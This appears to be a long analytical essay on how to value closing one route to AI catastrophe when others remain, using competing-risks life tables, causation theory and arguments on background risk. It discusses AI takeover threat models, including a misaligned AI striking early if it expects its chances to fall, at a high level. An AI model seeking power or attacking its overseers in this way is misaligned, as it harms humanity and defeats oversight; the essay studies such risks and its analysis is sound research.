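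That is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, but a planner may not need an accurate one. Suppose she estimates the three routes at 60%, 10% and 5%, but the true probabilities of the first two are 30% and 20%. Closing the first would still reduce the risk of catastrophe more, by 22.8 percentage points compared with 13.3. If errors as large as she thinks likely would reverse the ranking, the estimate responsible is the one most worth improving.

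### *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and its critics

People are also very uncertain about each individual route. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* examines how this uncertainty affects estimates of a single route, in which an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, posted the essay on the EA Forum as Froolow and entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker.

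Bates adapted a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. For example, alignment has to be hard, and an AI's attempts to gain power have to succeed on a huge scale. He asked 42 readers of online forums interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

He then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The results bunch at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give about 1.3%.

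Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where this risk is below 3%. He recommended that funders prepare separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world and spend much more on finding out which one we are in. He thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

His headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that very small values can pull down a long way. Commenters on the forum objected strongly, arguing that decisions about what to bet or spend should use the ordinary average over the simulated worlds, about 9.7%. The essay's own results support them. If one world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary average, which is already more than 1.6%. Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric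 mean and that his real point was the spread of results.

But random mixing also affects the spread. If one respondent gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer builds imaginary respondents by mixing their answers, the average falls to 2.6%, because hardly any of the mixtures are pessimistic at every step. When Bates kept each real respondent's answers together, the ordinary average was about 17.3%. He accepted that mixing might have roughly halved his result, but did not think this invalidated the method.

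Another critic objected that Carlsmith's model is conjunctive. If the same survey had used a disjunctive list like Soares's, it would have produced a much higher figure, which the critic expected to be just as unreliable.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is less useful to a planner valuing the closure of a route than its title might suggest. If her uncertainty about takeover is independent of her uncertainty about the other routes, closing the takeover route lowers the probability of catastrophe by the average probability of takeover multiplied by the chance of escaping the other routes. The result is the same whether that average comes from many similar worlds or from a few terrible ones and many safe ones. She should therefore use a figure like 9.7% or 17.3%, not 1.6%.

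The spread of possible risk levels matters for work that reduces a risk without eliminating it. Suppose misalignment is equally likely to pose a 1% or a 99% risk of catastrophe. If there were no other threats, eliminating this risk would raise our chance of avoiding catastrophe by an average of 50 percentage points. But a realistic amount of extra research might achieve very little, because there is almost no danger to remove if the risk is 1%, and the problem may be close to hopeless if it is 99%.

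It also matters whether the planner can influence which world she is in. One of Bates's critics gave the example of experts who split three to one over whether building aligned AI is hopeless. The answer may be a fixed fact about the technology. Or it may depend on who can build AGI, with alignment hopeless if anyone can but manageable if only well-resourced developers can. In that case, restricting access could turn a hopeless world into a manageable one. A figure like the 80% credence in a harsh world can be ambiguous in the same way.

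Models in which humanity has several layers of protection raise a similar problem. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model where doom requires four layers to fail. Someone with no idea how reliable the layers are might give each a 50% chance of holding if the previous ones have failed, which makes the chance of doom 6.25%. But alignment is one way of keeping AI under oversight, so if the alignment layer has failed, part of the oversight layer has failed too. If that reduces the chance that oversight holds from 50% to, say, 25%, the chance of doom rises to 9.4%.

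### When some bad outcomes are worse than others

The survival formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad. In the earlier example, a pandemic has a 60% chance of ending civilisation in the 2030s. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance of AI takeover in the 2040s. If both outcomes are worth nothing, preventing the pandemic gains 30% of the value of a good future, and preventing the takeover gains 20%.

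Now suppose the takeover would leave people alive in a world worth a fifth as much as a good future. Preventing the pandemic gains 36%, because even the futures that end in takeover are better than the ones that end in the pandemic. Preventing the takeover gains only 16%, because there is less to lose. The general rule is:

gain = chance that the route strikes first × (expected value of what would follow without it − value of the outcome it causes)

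This changes the answer even when a second catastrophe is certain. If the takeover was sure to happen in every future without a pandemic, preventing the pandemic would not raise the chance of survival, but it would still gain 12% of the value of a good future. By this measure, preventing a stable dictatorship can even make things worse, if only the dictatorship would have prevented a later extinction.

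Many of the catastrophes in the survey by Saeri and colleagues would be more ordinary ones whose harms add up, so a planner can largely add up the benefits of working on each of those risks.

How much the worst outcomes differ is partly an empirical question. Christiano thought that if AI took over, there was only a 50% chance that most humans would die within ten years. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and note that people might live in material prosperity after losing all influence over their future.

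The value of a takeover that humans survive also depends on whose interests count. The difference between dying and living comfortably under AI rule would be enormous to someone concerned mainly with people alive today, but might hardly matter to someone concerned with the next million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, counts it as an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI creates a future of almost no value but keeps humans around as we keep giant pandas. On that view, valuing the takeover at a fifth of a good future is far too high.

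Forethought is more interested in differences among the futures that count as survival. Its target is a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom called Maxipok, which tells anyone acting for the good of all to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe before and after some action, and K₀ and K₁ the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The action's total effect is then

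gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the value of making survival more likely, and the second is the value of making survival better or worse. In Forethought's main example, governments can form a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but locks in authoritarian control and permanently reduces the value of civilisation by 5%. With K₀ set at 1, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government does more harm than good, although a planner who looked only at survival would favour it.

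Bostrom's defence, to which Forethought is replying, is that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and he suggests that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually converge on something near the best possible future. If so, the second term would usually be negligible. He accepts that existential risk is a less useful concept if many plausible futures lie between these extremes.

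Forethought answers that a dictator with permanent power could produce a future of almost any quality. Such a ruler might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep the same preferences. That seems a strong objection to convergence under a dictatorship. It has less force against Bostrom's point about extinction, because extinction leaves no one to improve anything. Classifying outcomes only as survival or catastrophe is therefore a reasonable guide to the value of preventing an extinction-level pandemic, provided the preventive measures do not make the surviving future worse. It is a poorer guide to the value of preventing a few people from seizing power, because their aims could make the result anything from tolerable to worse than extinction.

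## Adding time with cause-deleted life tables

The calculations so far count a future as lost whether catastrophe comes in the first year of the period or the last, so they leave out the years people gain when they block one route and another leads to catastrophe later. Demographers have dealt with a similar problem since the early twentieth century. A person usually dies of one disease among several that could have killed her, and demographers call these causes *competing risks*. If doctors cure a cancer that would have killed a woman at 62, and she then dies of a heart attack at 70, the cure has given her eight years.

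A *cause-deleted life table* estimates how long people would live if one cause of death disappeared and the death rates from all other causes stayed the same.

### Building the table

The table is built from *hazards*. For a cause of death, the hazard at a given age is the rate at which it kills people who are still alive at that age. For a route to AI catastrophe, the hazard at a given time is the rate at which it leads to catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The calculation has four steps.

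1. Add up the hazards of all the causes at each age to get the total hazard.
2. Subtract the hazard of the cause to be removed.
3. Use what remains to find the chance of surviving to each age. If the remaining hazard at age s is h(s), the chance of surviving to age t is exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds), so what matters is the total hazard a person has accumulated by then.
4. Add up these chances over all ages. The result is the new life expectancy.

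At US death rates for 1991, for example, 5.15% of women who reached 60 died before 65, and tumours caused 42.5% of those deaths. Subtracting the tumour deaths leaves 2.96%. The cause-deleted figure is slightly higher, at 3.00%, because a few of the women who would have died of tumours would die of something else before 65.

The correction is tiny within one age group, but the women saved still face the risk of dying from other causes in every later one. Removing tumours as a cause of death raises the share of women who reach 85 from 42% to 53%, and life expectancy at birth from 78.9 years to about 82.5. At the original death rates, 21% of women would die of tumours, but removing tumours lengthens the average life by only about 4.5%.

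### Keyfitz and the Taeuber paradox

Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, set out two arguments about a cure for cancer. The first was that a cure should reduce deaths by about 18%, because cancer caused nearly 18% of American deaths. The second was that everyone dies of something, so eventually there would be as many deaths as before, and the cure would only have let people die of heart disease instead. He called this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

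The first argument is right about the short run. Keyfitz estimated that if a cure saved 30,000 Americans in its first month, only about 24 of them would die of something else that month. But over the following decades, the people saved would reach the ages when heart disease is common, and most of the fall in deaths would disappear. Keyfitz estimated that life expectancy would still rise by 2.265 years, or about 3%, for American men at 1964 death rates.

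He thought it "plainly too strong" to say that a cure would make no difference because those saved would die of something else. That claim is the medical version of "something else would get us anyway", and he replied that a cure's benefit depends on how soon the next cause of death would follow. Eliminating tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth lengthened life appreciably because the next danger was usually a long way off. The causes that remained by the 1970s were concentrated in old age, so each new cure lengthened life less.

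Later official estimates are of similar size. The National Center for Health Statistics' *U.S. Decennial Life Tables for 1989-91* (1999) estimates that eliminating cancer would add 3.36 years to life expectancy at birth and that eliminating the major cardiovascular diseases would add 6.73. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* puts the chance of dying of heart disease at 31%, but estimates that eliminating it would add only about four years.

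Keyfitz was more interested in small improvements than in total eradication, since research is more likely to prevent 1% of cancer deaths than all of them. At 1964 rates, preventing 1% of cancer deaths would lengthen the average American man's life by 0.030%. The same reduction would add 0.084% for cardiovascular and kidney disease and 0.013% for motor accidents. The gain for motor accidents is nearly half the gain for cancer because accident victims are so much younger.

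A funder can use these figures to divide a research budget. She multiplies each figure by the percentage of deaths from that cause that a given sum could prevent, then spends the money where the product is largest. A planner could do the same for routes to catastrophe if she could estimate how much a given sum would reduce each hazard.

### Why cancer cost more years in 2000 than in 1970

American life expectancy rose from 70.7 years in 1970 to 77.0 in 2000, and falling cancer mortality contributed about a quarter of a year to that increase. Yet *An integrated approach to cause-of-death analysis* (Beltran-Sanchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo, 2008) showed that eliminating cancer would have added 2.54 years to life expectancy in 1970 and 3.27 years in 2000.

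Beltran-Sanchez and colleagues separated this change into two parts. Falling cancer mortality reduced the years lost to cancer by 0.27, while falling mortality from other causes, above all heart disease, increased them by 1.00. Many people who died of cancer in 1970 would soon have died of a heart attack anyway. By 2000, a similar patient saved from cancer could expect to live longer, so a cure would have been worth more.

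The same effect appeared for every cause they examined. Heart disease reduced life expectancy by 6.20 years in 1970 and by 3.93 years in 2000, and the drop would have been larger if other causes had not also become less deadly.

Similarly, if biosecurity improves, a year of successful alignment work saves more, even if alignment researchers are no more effective. Economists would call the two efforts complements. A funder who counts only the years that closing the takeover route would add today could therefore undervalue work that will add more years once others have reduced the remaining hazards.

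### Three routes with yearly hazards

Suppose takeover by misaligned AI has a hazard of 4% a year, gradual loss of human influence 3%, and misuse 2%. These numbers are invented and assumed constant. The total hazard is 9% a year, so the chance of surviving 25 years is exp(−0.09 × 25), or 10.5%. With a constant hazard, the expected time to catastrophe is one divided by the hazard, or about 11 years.

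| Route closed | 25-year survival | Expected time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 11.1 years |
| Takeover | 28.7% | 20.0 years |
| Gradual loss of influence | 22.3% | 16.7 years |
| Misuse | 17.4% | 14.3 years |

Closing the takeover route raises 25-year survival by about 18 percentage points. The general rule for independent routes gives the same answer, multiplying takeover's stand-alone probability over 25 years (63.2%) by the chance of escaping the other two routes (28.7%).

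The hazards also show how much the answer depends on the choice of period.

| Period | Survival now | Survival without takeover | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 63.8% | 77.9% | 14.1 points |
| 15 years | 25.9% | 47.2% | 21.3 points |
| 50 years | 1.1% | 8.2% | 7.1 points |
| 100 years | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |

Closing the route nearly doubles the chance of survival over 15 years but hardly affects survival over a century, because the two remaining hazards then have much longer to act. A claim that closing one route gains almost nothing should therefore state the period it covers. The expected delay is almost nine years in every row, and its value depends on what people can do with the extra time.

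A claim that a project "halved the risk" could refer to either the yearly hazard or the probability over the whole period, and halving one is worth a different amount from halving the other when the risk is large. If research halved the yearly hazard from takeover, from 4% to 2%, the stand-alone probability over 25 years would fall from 63% to 39%, a reduction of less than half. Overall survival would rise by only 6.8 points, while removing the remaining 2% hazard would add another 11.3.

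The gain also depends on whether the hazards are spread out or bunched together in time. Suppose there is no danger for ten years, after which the three routes have hazards of 40%, 30% and 20% a year. The expected time to catastrophe is again 11.1 years, but closing the takeover route raises it only to 12 years, a gain of less than one year instead of nine.

Human mortality is closer to the bunched case. If people faced the same death rate at every age, removing a cause responsible for 18% of deaths would lengthen life by 22%, far more than the 3% that Keyfitz found for cancer. His small figure is therefore not a reliable guide to AI. A planner first has to decide whether the other routes would follow soon after the one she closes. They might if a single advance, such as the first superintelligent system, opened all of them at about the same time. They would be further apart if engineered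 pandemics became possible years before an AI could take over.

### Converting a first-cause probability

Many published estimates, like Christiano's, divide the total risk among causes. We can use hazards to convert a route's share of that risk into the gain from closing it.

Suppose the total risk of catastrophe over some period is 80%, and takeover comes first in 50 of those 80 percentage points. As with Christiano's figures, blocking takeover would reduce the total risk by only some of those 50 points.

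To estimate how many, assume that the routes are independent and that their hazards are *proportional*, meaning that takeover makes up the same share of the total hazard throughout. That share must be 50/80, or five eighths, which leaves three eighths for the other routes. The survival probability without takeover is then

(current survival probability)^(share of the other routes) = 0.20^(3/8) ≈ 55%

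So the risk falls by about 35 points, from 80% to about 45%. Blocking takeover doesn't remove the other 15 points, because in those cases people suffer another catastrophe before the period ends.

Proportional hazards is a convenient assumption with no special justification. If takeover always came before the other dangers, half of all futures would avoid it, and the other routes would cause catastrophe in 30% of all futures, which is 60% of those that avoided takeover. They would cause catastrophe at the same 60% rate in the futures saved from takeover, so the total risk after closing the route would be 60%. If takeover always came after the other dangers, the futures saved from it would already have passed those dangers, and the total risk would fall to 30%.

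| Assumptions | Risk after closing takeover | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, takeover always earlier | 60% | 20 points |
| Independent, hazards proportional | 45% | 35 points |
| Independent, takeover always later | 30% | 50 points |
| No assumption about timing or independence | 30% to 80% | 0 to 50 points |

A forecaster who gives a first-cause figure could narrow this range a good deal just by adding when she expects each route to strike.

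We can avoid these assumptions by dividing the losses among the causes without asking what would have happened if one were removed. Andersen, Canudas-Romo and Keiding propose a measure of life years lost that does not require the causes to be independent, and in which the years lost to each cause add up exactly to the total. In the three-route example, an average of 15.1 of the next 25 years are lost to catastrophe, and this method would assign 6.7 of them to takeover. But closing the takeover route would recover only 4.3 of those years, since the rest would be lost to the other routes. The measure is good for describing which routes the losses come from, but a planner who used it to value her work would overstate the benefit.

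### Independence cannot be tested from the deaths

Even with millions of death certificates, a demographer cannot tell whether two causes of death are independent, because each certificate records when someone died and of what, but not when the next disease would have killed them.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that data on deaths cannot close this gap. For any observed pattern of deaths, there is a model with independent causes that reproduces it exactly, and there are infinitely many models with dependent causes that also do. A good fit between the independent model and the records is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

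The models can give very different estimates of what a cure would achieve. In one version of an example that Tsiatis constructed, people who would die later of one disease tend to die sooner of the other. If the second disease disappeared, 37% of people would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units), but the usual calculation gives 14%. He did not intend the example to resemble any real pair of diseases. He concluded that a realistic answer requires studying the biology as well as the records.

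The problem has affected how people judge the war on cancer, which President Nixon declared in 1971. By 2000, the age-adjusted cancer death rate was about the same as in the early 1970s, so many people called the war a failure. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, pointed out that deaths from cardiovascular disease had fallen dramatically over the same period. If the people saved from heart attacks were unusually prone to cancer, their cancer deaths could have hidden real progress against the disease.

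Honoré and Lleras-Muney give an example of what can be known without assuming anything about how the risks depend on each other. In it, 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease by age 60 and 10% have died of cancer. If cancer had been the only danger, between 75% and 90% would have survived to 60. The figure is 90% if none of the people who died of cardiovascular disease would have died of cancer by then, and 75% if all of them would have. The range in the last row of the table above comes from the same reasoning.

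With real data, such ranges were so wide that they did not show whether survival from cancer had improved or worsened between 1970 and 2000. To narrow them, Honoré and Lleras-Muney assumed that medical progress had stretched everyone's time until death from each disease by a constant factor. They estimated that the time until death from cancer had grown by about 10% for white men and between 15% and 20% for white women. When they also assumed independence, the estimates were about 6% and 9%. Kim (2023) used a different method to calculate the bounds on an extended version of the data and found different patterns, so conclusions about progress against cancer still depend partly on the method.

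Statisticians can sometimes get around Tsiatis's result by comparing different kinds of people, and *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) establishes conditions under which this works. With AI, nobody can make the equivalent comparison, because there is no population of civilisations that regulate AI differently to observe. The hazards themselves are guesses, and so is any figure for how they are related.

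A planner can also ask forecasters directly how likely catastrophe would be if takeover were impossible, instead of working backwards from recorded catastrophes. Their answers may well be wrong, but they already include the forecasters' views about timing and dependence, so she does not need to convert them.

### Which way dependence is likely to push the answer

Keyfitz expected people saved from cancer to be more susceptible than average to heart disease and other illnesses, so he regarded his estimates, which assume that causes of death are independent, as upper limits. Honoré and Lleras-Muney describe two ways such a link can arise. Smoking and obesity contribute to both cancer and heart disease. People also differ in their genes and habits, so even if the two diseases were independent for each individual, those who died of one would include many who were at high risk from the other.

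The second reason applies to a planner who does not know whether her world is harsh or mild. Suppose again that the total risk is 80%, with takeover striking first in 50 of those 80 points, but that this is an average over two equally likely worlds with survival probabilities of 1% and 39%. Takeover makes up five eighths of the hazard in both. Closing the takeover route raises survival to 18% in the harsh world and 70% in the mild one, an average of 44%. The gain is 24 points instead of 35, even though the published figures would be the same.

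The standard conversion from first-cause figures is therefore too optimistic if the routes share causes, and too pessimistic if they tend to occur in different worlds, as terrorism and dictatorship might.

Keyfitz also considered that cancer and heart disease may only be different effects of ageing in the body's cells. If so, curing one might make little difference, and the proper target would be ageing itself. People who want to slow AI development could make the same argument about takeover and misuse, if both come from building powerful systems faster than anyone can make them safe. A life table cannot settle whether they are right, because the statistician chooses its categories.

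Beltran-Sanchez and colleagues therefore call the cause-deleted table a calculation, not a forecast. It would be a forecast only if people could prevent every death from the cause and other death rates did not change. They consider the second condition a tolerable first approximation for broad groups such as infections, violence, heart disease and cancer, but it is hard to defend for diabetes, which often accompanies other causes of death. By the same standard, one might delete takeover or engineered pandemics from a table of AI risks, but not competition between AI companies, which contributes to the other routes.

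### Humanity need not die of something

Everyone eventually dies, whichever diseases doctors cure, so the whole benefit of curing cancer is the extra years of life and the suffering it prevents. Humanity is in the same position only if the hazards never fall far enough to leave a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. With constant hazards of 4%, 3% and 2%, catastrophe is eventually certain, and closing the takeover route can only delay it.

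But suppose the same three hazards halve every ten years, as people learn to control AI systems and defend themselves against misuse. The total hazard over all time is then finite, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is 27%. Closing the takeover route at the start raises that chance to 49%.

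## Judging what a delay is worth when another route follows

Even if another route would have led to catastrophe, it matters when that catastrophe would have happened. Philosophers of causation have studied similar cases, in which an event has a backup cause.

### Preemption and simultaneous causes

A popular test says that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, describe the idea behind it as the favourite starting point for explaining causation. But the test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. In an example that David Lewis (2000) discusses in *Causation As Influence*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would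 have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers.

This is *preemption*, in which one cause acts first and prevents another that would have produced the same outcome. If the two rocks had hit the bottle at the same time, neither child would have had a better claim to have broken it. Lewis reserves "overdetermination" for such ties, but other philosophers use it for any outcome with a backup cause.

The philosopher L. A. Paul suggested a better test, which is to ask whether the event would have happened later, or not at all, without the supposed cause. The bottle would have lasted slightly longer without Suzy's throw, while removing Billy's would not have delayed the break. Similarly, nobody denies that hanging killed the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly, even though he would have died eventually.

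For a planner, the length of the delay matters more than what it is called. Without Suzy, the bottle would have lasted a fraction of a second longer, while a pardon might have given Kelly decades more to live. There may also be no delay at all. If a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, the soldiers advance because of the major's order, since he outranks the sergeant, but they would have advanced just as soon on the sergeant's order alone.

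If two misaligned AI systems were ready to seize power on the same day, disabling one would gain nothing. But if an engineered pandemic would come ten years before an AI takeover, preventing the pandemic would gain ten years, even if the takeover is certain.

### Ten years between two certain catastrophes

Suppose an engineered pandemic will end civilisation in year 5 unless someone prevents it, and misaligned AI will take over in year 15 unless someone prevents that. Everyone is busy with the pandemic until year 5, so they have only the following ten years to work on preventing takeover.

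| What people do | Result |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | Catastrophe in year 5 |
| Prevent only the takeover | Catastrophe in year 5 |
| Prevent only the pandemic | Catastrophe in year 15 |
| Prevent the pandemic, then use the ten years to get a 40% chance of preventing the takeover | 40% chance of survival, otherwise catastrophe in year 15 |

Preventing only the pandemic doesn't bring lasting safety, but it gives eight billion people ten more years, or about 80 billion years of life in total. If there is also a 40% chance of preventing takeover during those years, preventing the pandemic raises the chance of long-term survival by 40 percentage points. Work on preventing takeover is worth nothing unless someone prevents the pandemic. If the pandemic were 80% likely instead of certain, that work would keep a fifth of its value even if no one worked to prevent the pandemic.

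The general rule for closing a route also gives a gain of 40 points, because the takeover's stand-alone probability is 60% after allowing for the work people would do during the ten years to prevent it. The rule gives a gain of zero when another route is certain to follow, but the takeover is certain only if nobody does that work. Anyone who calls a later route certain should therefore say whether they have allowed for such work.

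One way to get the 40% is to suppose that each year brings a 5% chance of finding a reliable way to prevent takeover. A two-year gap would then give a chance of about 10%, and a twenty-year gap about 64%.

The example also assumes that nothing follows the takeover. If a war were due in year 25 and a permanent dictatorship in year 35, each with the same 40% chance of being prevented in the ten years before it, preventing the pandemic would add only 6.4 percentage points to the chance of lasting survival.

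### State risks and step risks

Extra time reduces some dangers and increases others. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk, a distinction that seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates while the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new condition, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

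AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Engineered pandemics are closer to a state risk, because the chance of an attack recurs every year that many people can make a dangerous virus and defences are poor. A step can also create a state risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did.

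The table compares three dangers that people might face after preventing an early pandemic. It gives their chance of getting past each one if they take the step, or end the dangerous state, at different times.

| Remaining danger | At once | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step with a fixed 50% risk | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Step with a 50% risk that halves every ten years | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
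| State with a 5% risk each year | 100% | 60% | 36% |

If the danger comes from a single step, delaying it gives people more years of life but no better chance of surviving the step, unless they use the time to make it safer. If the danger comes from a state, where the risk builds up the longer they stay in it, they need to end that state as soon as they can.

People will probably face both kinds at once, living with some state risks while they prepare for the step to superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares them to a patient with heart disease. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon makes the operation safer, but the patient may die first. He cites an earlier model in which the best time to take the step is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. If another year of research would raise the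 chance of surviving the step from 50% to 52%, a proportional gain of 4%, the wait is worthwhile as long as the other dangers carry less than about a 4% risk of catastrophe that year.

In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years. If safety research is fast, there is soon little left to gain by waiting, and if it is very slow, waiting hardly helps. But he considers only the interests of people alive today, so his background danger includes ordinary deaths from disease and ageing, about 170,000 a day. A planner concerned with the survival of humanity would leave those deaths out and might wait much longer. Bostrom notes that he found in earlier work that even very long delays could be best by that standard if they lowered existential risk.

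The other routes matter to such a planner too. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, so delaying it tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise it otherwise.

Postponing superintelligence means accepting years of danger that building it sooner might have cut short. Preventing a pandemic in year 5 involves no such trade-off, because it adds years that people would not otherwise have had. Dangers in those years can reduce the benefit but cannot outweigh it unless they lead to something worse than the pandemic. In the two-date example, a background risk of 1% a year would lower the gain from 40 points to about 36.

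### Thorstad on background risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing any one risk is worth less the more dangerous the rest of the future is. If we discount the value of blocking one route because others remain open, we therefore have to count dangers in later centuries too.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that a catastrophe would deprive humanity of a million years with ten billion people alive, or 10¹⁶ years of life. With their highest range for the risk, each year of life saved would cost between $0.125 and $5.

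But if the total risk of extinction is 20% a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries instead of ten thousand. The cost per year of life then rises to between $50 and $200, even if the money reduces biological risk in every future century. If it reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 for the best global health charities. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two lower ranges for the biological risk, the cost is $35,000 to $3.1 million.

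His other paper on the subject, *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simpler model. Every century has the same value v, and every century brings the same risk r of extinction. Then

expected value of the future = v × (1 − r) / r

gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk = f × v

The gain does not depend on r. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century, because the next century is as dangerous as this one would have been. This is like the two-date example with an endless series of later routes, none of which can be closed.

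The main reply is that we may live in a *time of perils*, a limited period in which the risk is high but after which it will fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing today's risk enormously valuable, if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries at their present value.

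| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of a long life afterwards and should spend heavily to improve that chance. The second will almost certainly die during the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

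Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that it will, because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so risk should first rise and then fall as they grow. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while people worried about AI and bioterrorism blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others. A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, treats technology as the source of danger and still finds that faster development usually lowers the total risk. They allow that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse the result.

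Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. It might do this by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage such risks. Bostrom suggests a less drastic possibility, in which aligned superintelligence helps people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. If AI would end the dangerous period in either way, avoiding AI takeover leads to a much safer state, and a planner can reasonably use something like the 40 points from the two-date example. If new routes to catastrophe keep opening, the 6.4 points are a better guide.

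Thorstad's argument is strong against anyone who multiplies a small reduction in risk by millions of years of future life, but it has little force against preventing catastrophe for the sake of people already alive. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% saves 160 million of them in expectation, whatever happens in later centuries.

### Which AI routes are likely to come first

Misuse could come before takeover because it needs only a system that helps a person do harm, while the usual argument for expecting takeover assumes a much more capable system. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler explains that the book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about superintelligence, not existing systems. Its argument would not apply if progress stopped before superintelligence. Adler adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently announced that their systems had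 reached new levels of risk, though these were still not superintelligent.

But an AI takeover could happen before any AI is superintelligent. Sotala argued that skill in cyberattacks or biological weapons might be enough, and that an AI might attack early if it expected its chances of success to fall.

It is no clearer when the other routes would come in the sequence. A nuclear state that feared losing its deterrent would have to strike before its rival finished building superintelligence, so war could come before either kind of takeover. A small group might need superintelligence to seize the whole world, but a government could use weaker systems against its own opponents. Humanity's gradual loss of influence can begin early but take decades to become irreversible.

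The routes may also open at almost the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists AI takeover, takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and new weapons such as drone swarms among the challenges of a single period of very rapid progress. If that is right, closing one of these routes might delay catastrophe by months instead of decades. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues does not establish which route would open first, since it covered only the years up to 2030.

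A planner who is unsure of the order can weight each possible order by its probability. Suppose the planner in the two-date example is only 60% confident that the pandemic comes first. Preventing whichever route comes first is worth 40 points, and work on the other is worth nothing by itself. Preventing the pandemic is then worth 24 points on average, and preventing the takeover is worth 16.

A route can open years before it leads to catastrophe. If misuse becomes possible five years before takeover and has a 2% chance each year of ending civilisation, it will do so before takeover becomes possible in about 10% of futures. The earlier danger therefore removes only about a tenth of the value of work on preventing takeover. To show that someone must deal with misuse first, the argument needs evidence that misuse is likely to be fatal soon, as well as evidence that it is already possible.

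### Losing a warning

Preventing an early disaster could have a drawback if the disaster would have frightened people into preventing a worse one. This can apply only to disasters that fall short of a full catastrophe, because nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

Suppose terrorists use AI to kill ten million people in year 3, and the attack alarms governments enough to raise the chance of preventing a later takeover from 40% to 50%. If the takeover would kill everyone, that increase would save 800 million people in expectation. So the harm done by the attack isn't enough reason to dismiss the objection.

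The value of the warning depends on governments reacting usefully. They might restrict access to AI models, which would make another attack harder but do little about misaligned systems inside the companies that build them. They might also make things worse, as in Barak's "hot mess" scenario, where panic after an attack helps drive AI development into secrecy. If alarm is as likely to lower the chance of preventing takeover by 10 percentage points as to raise it by 10, the warning has no expected value to set against the ten million deaths.

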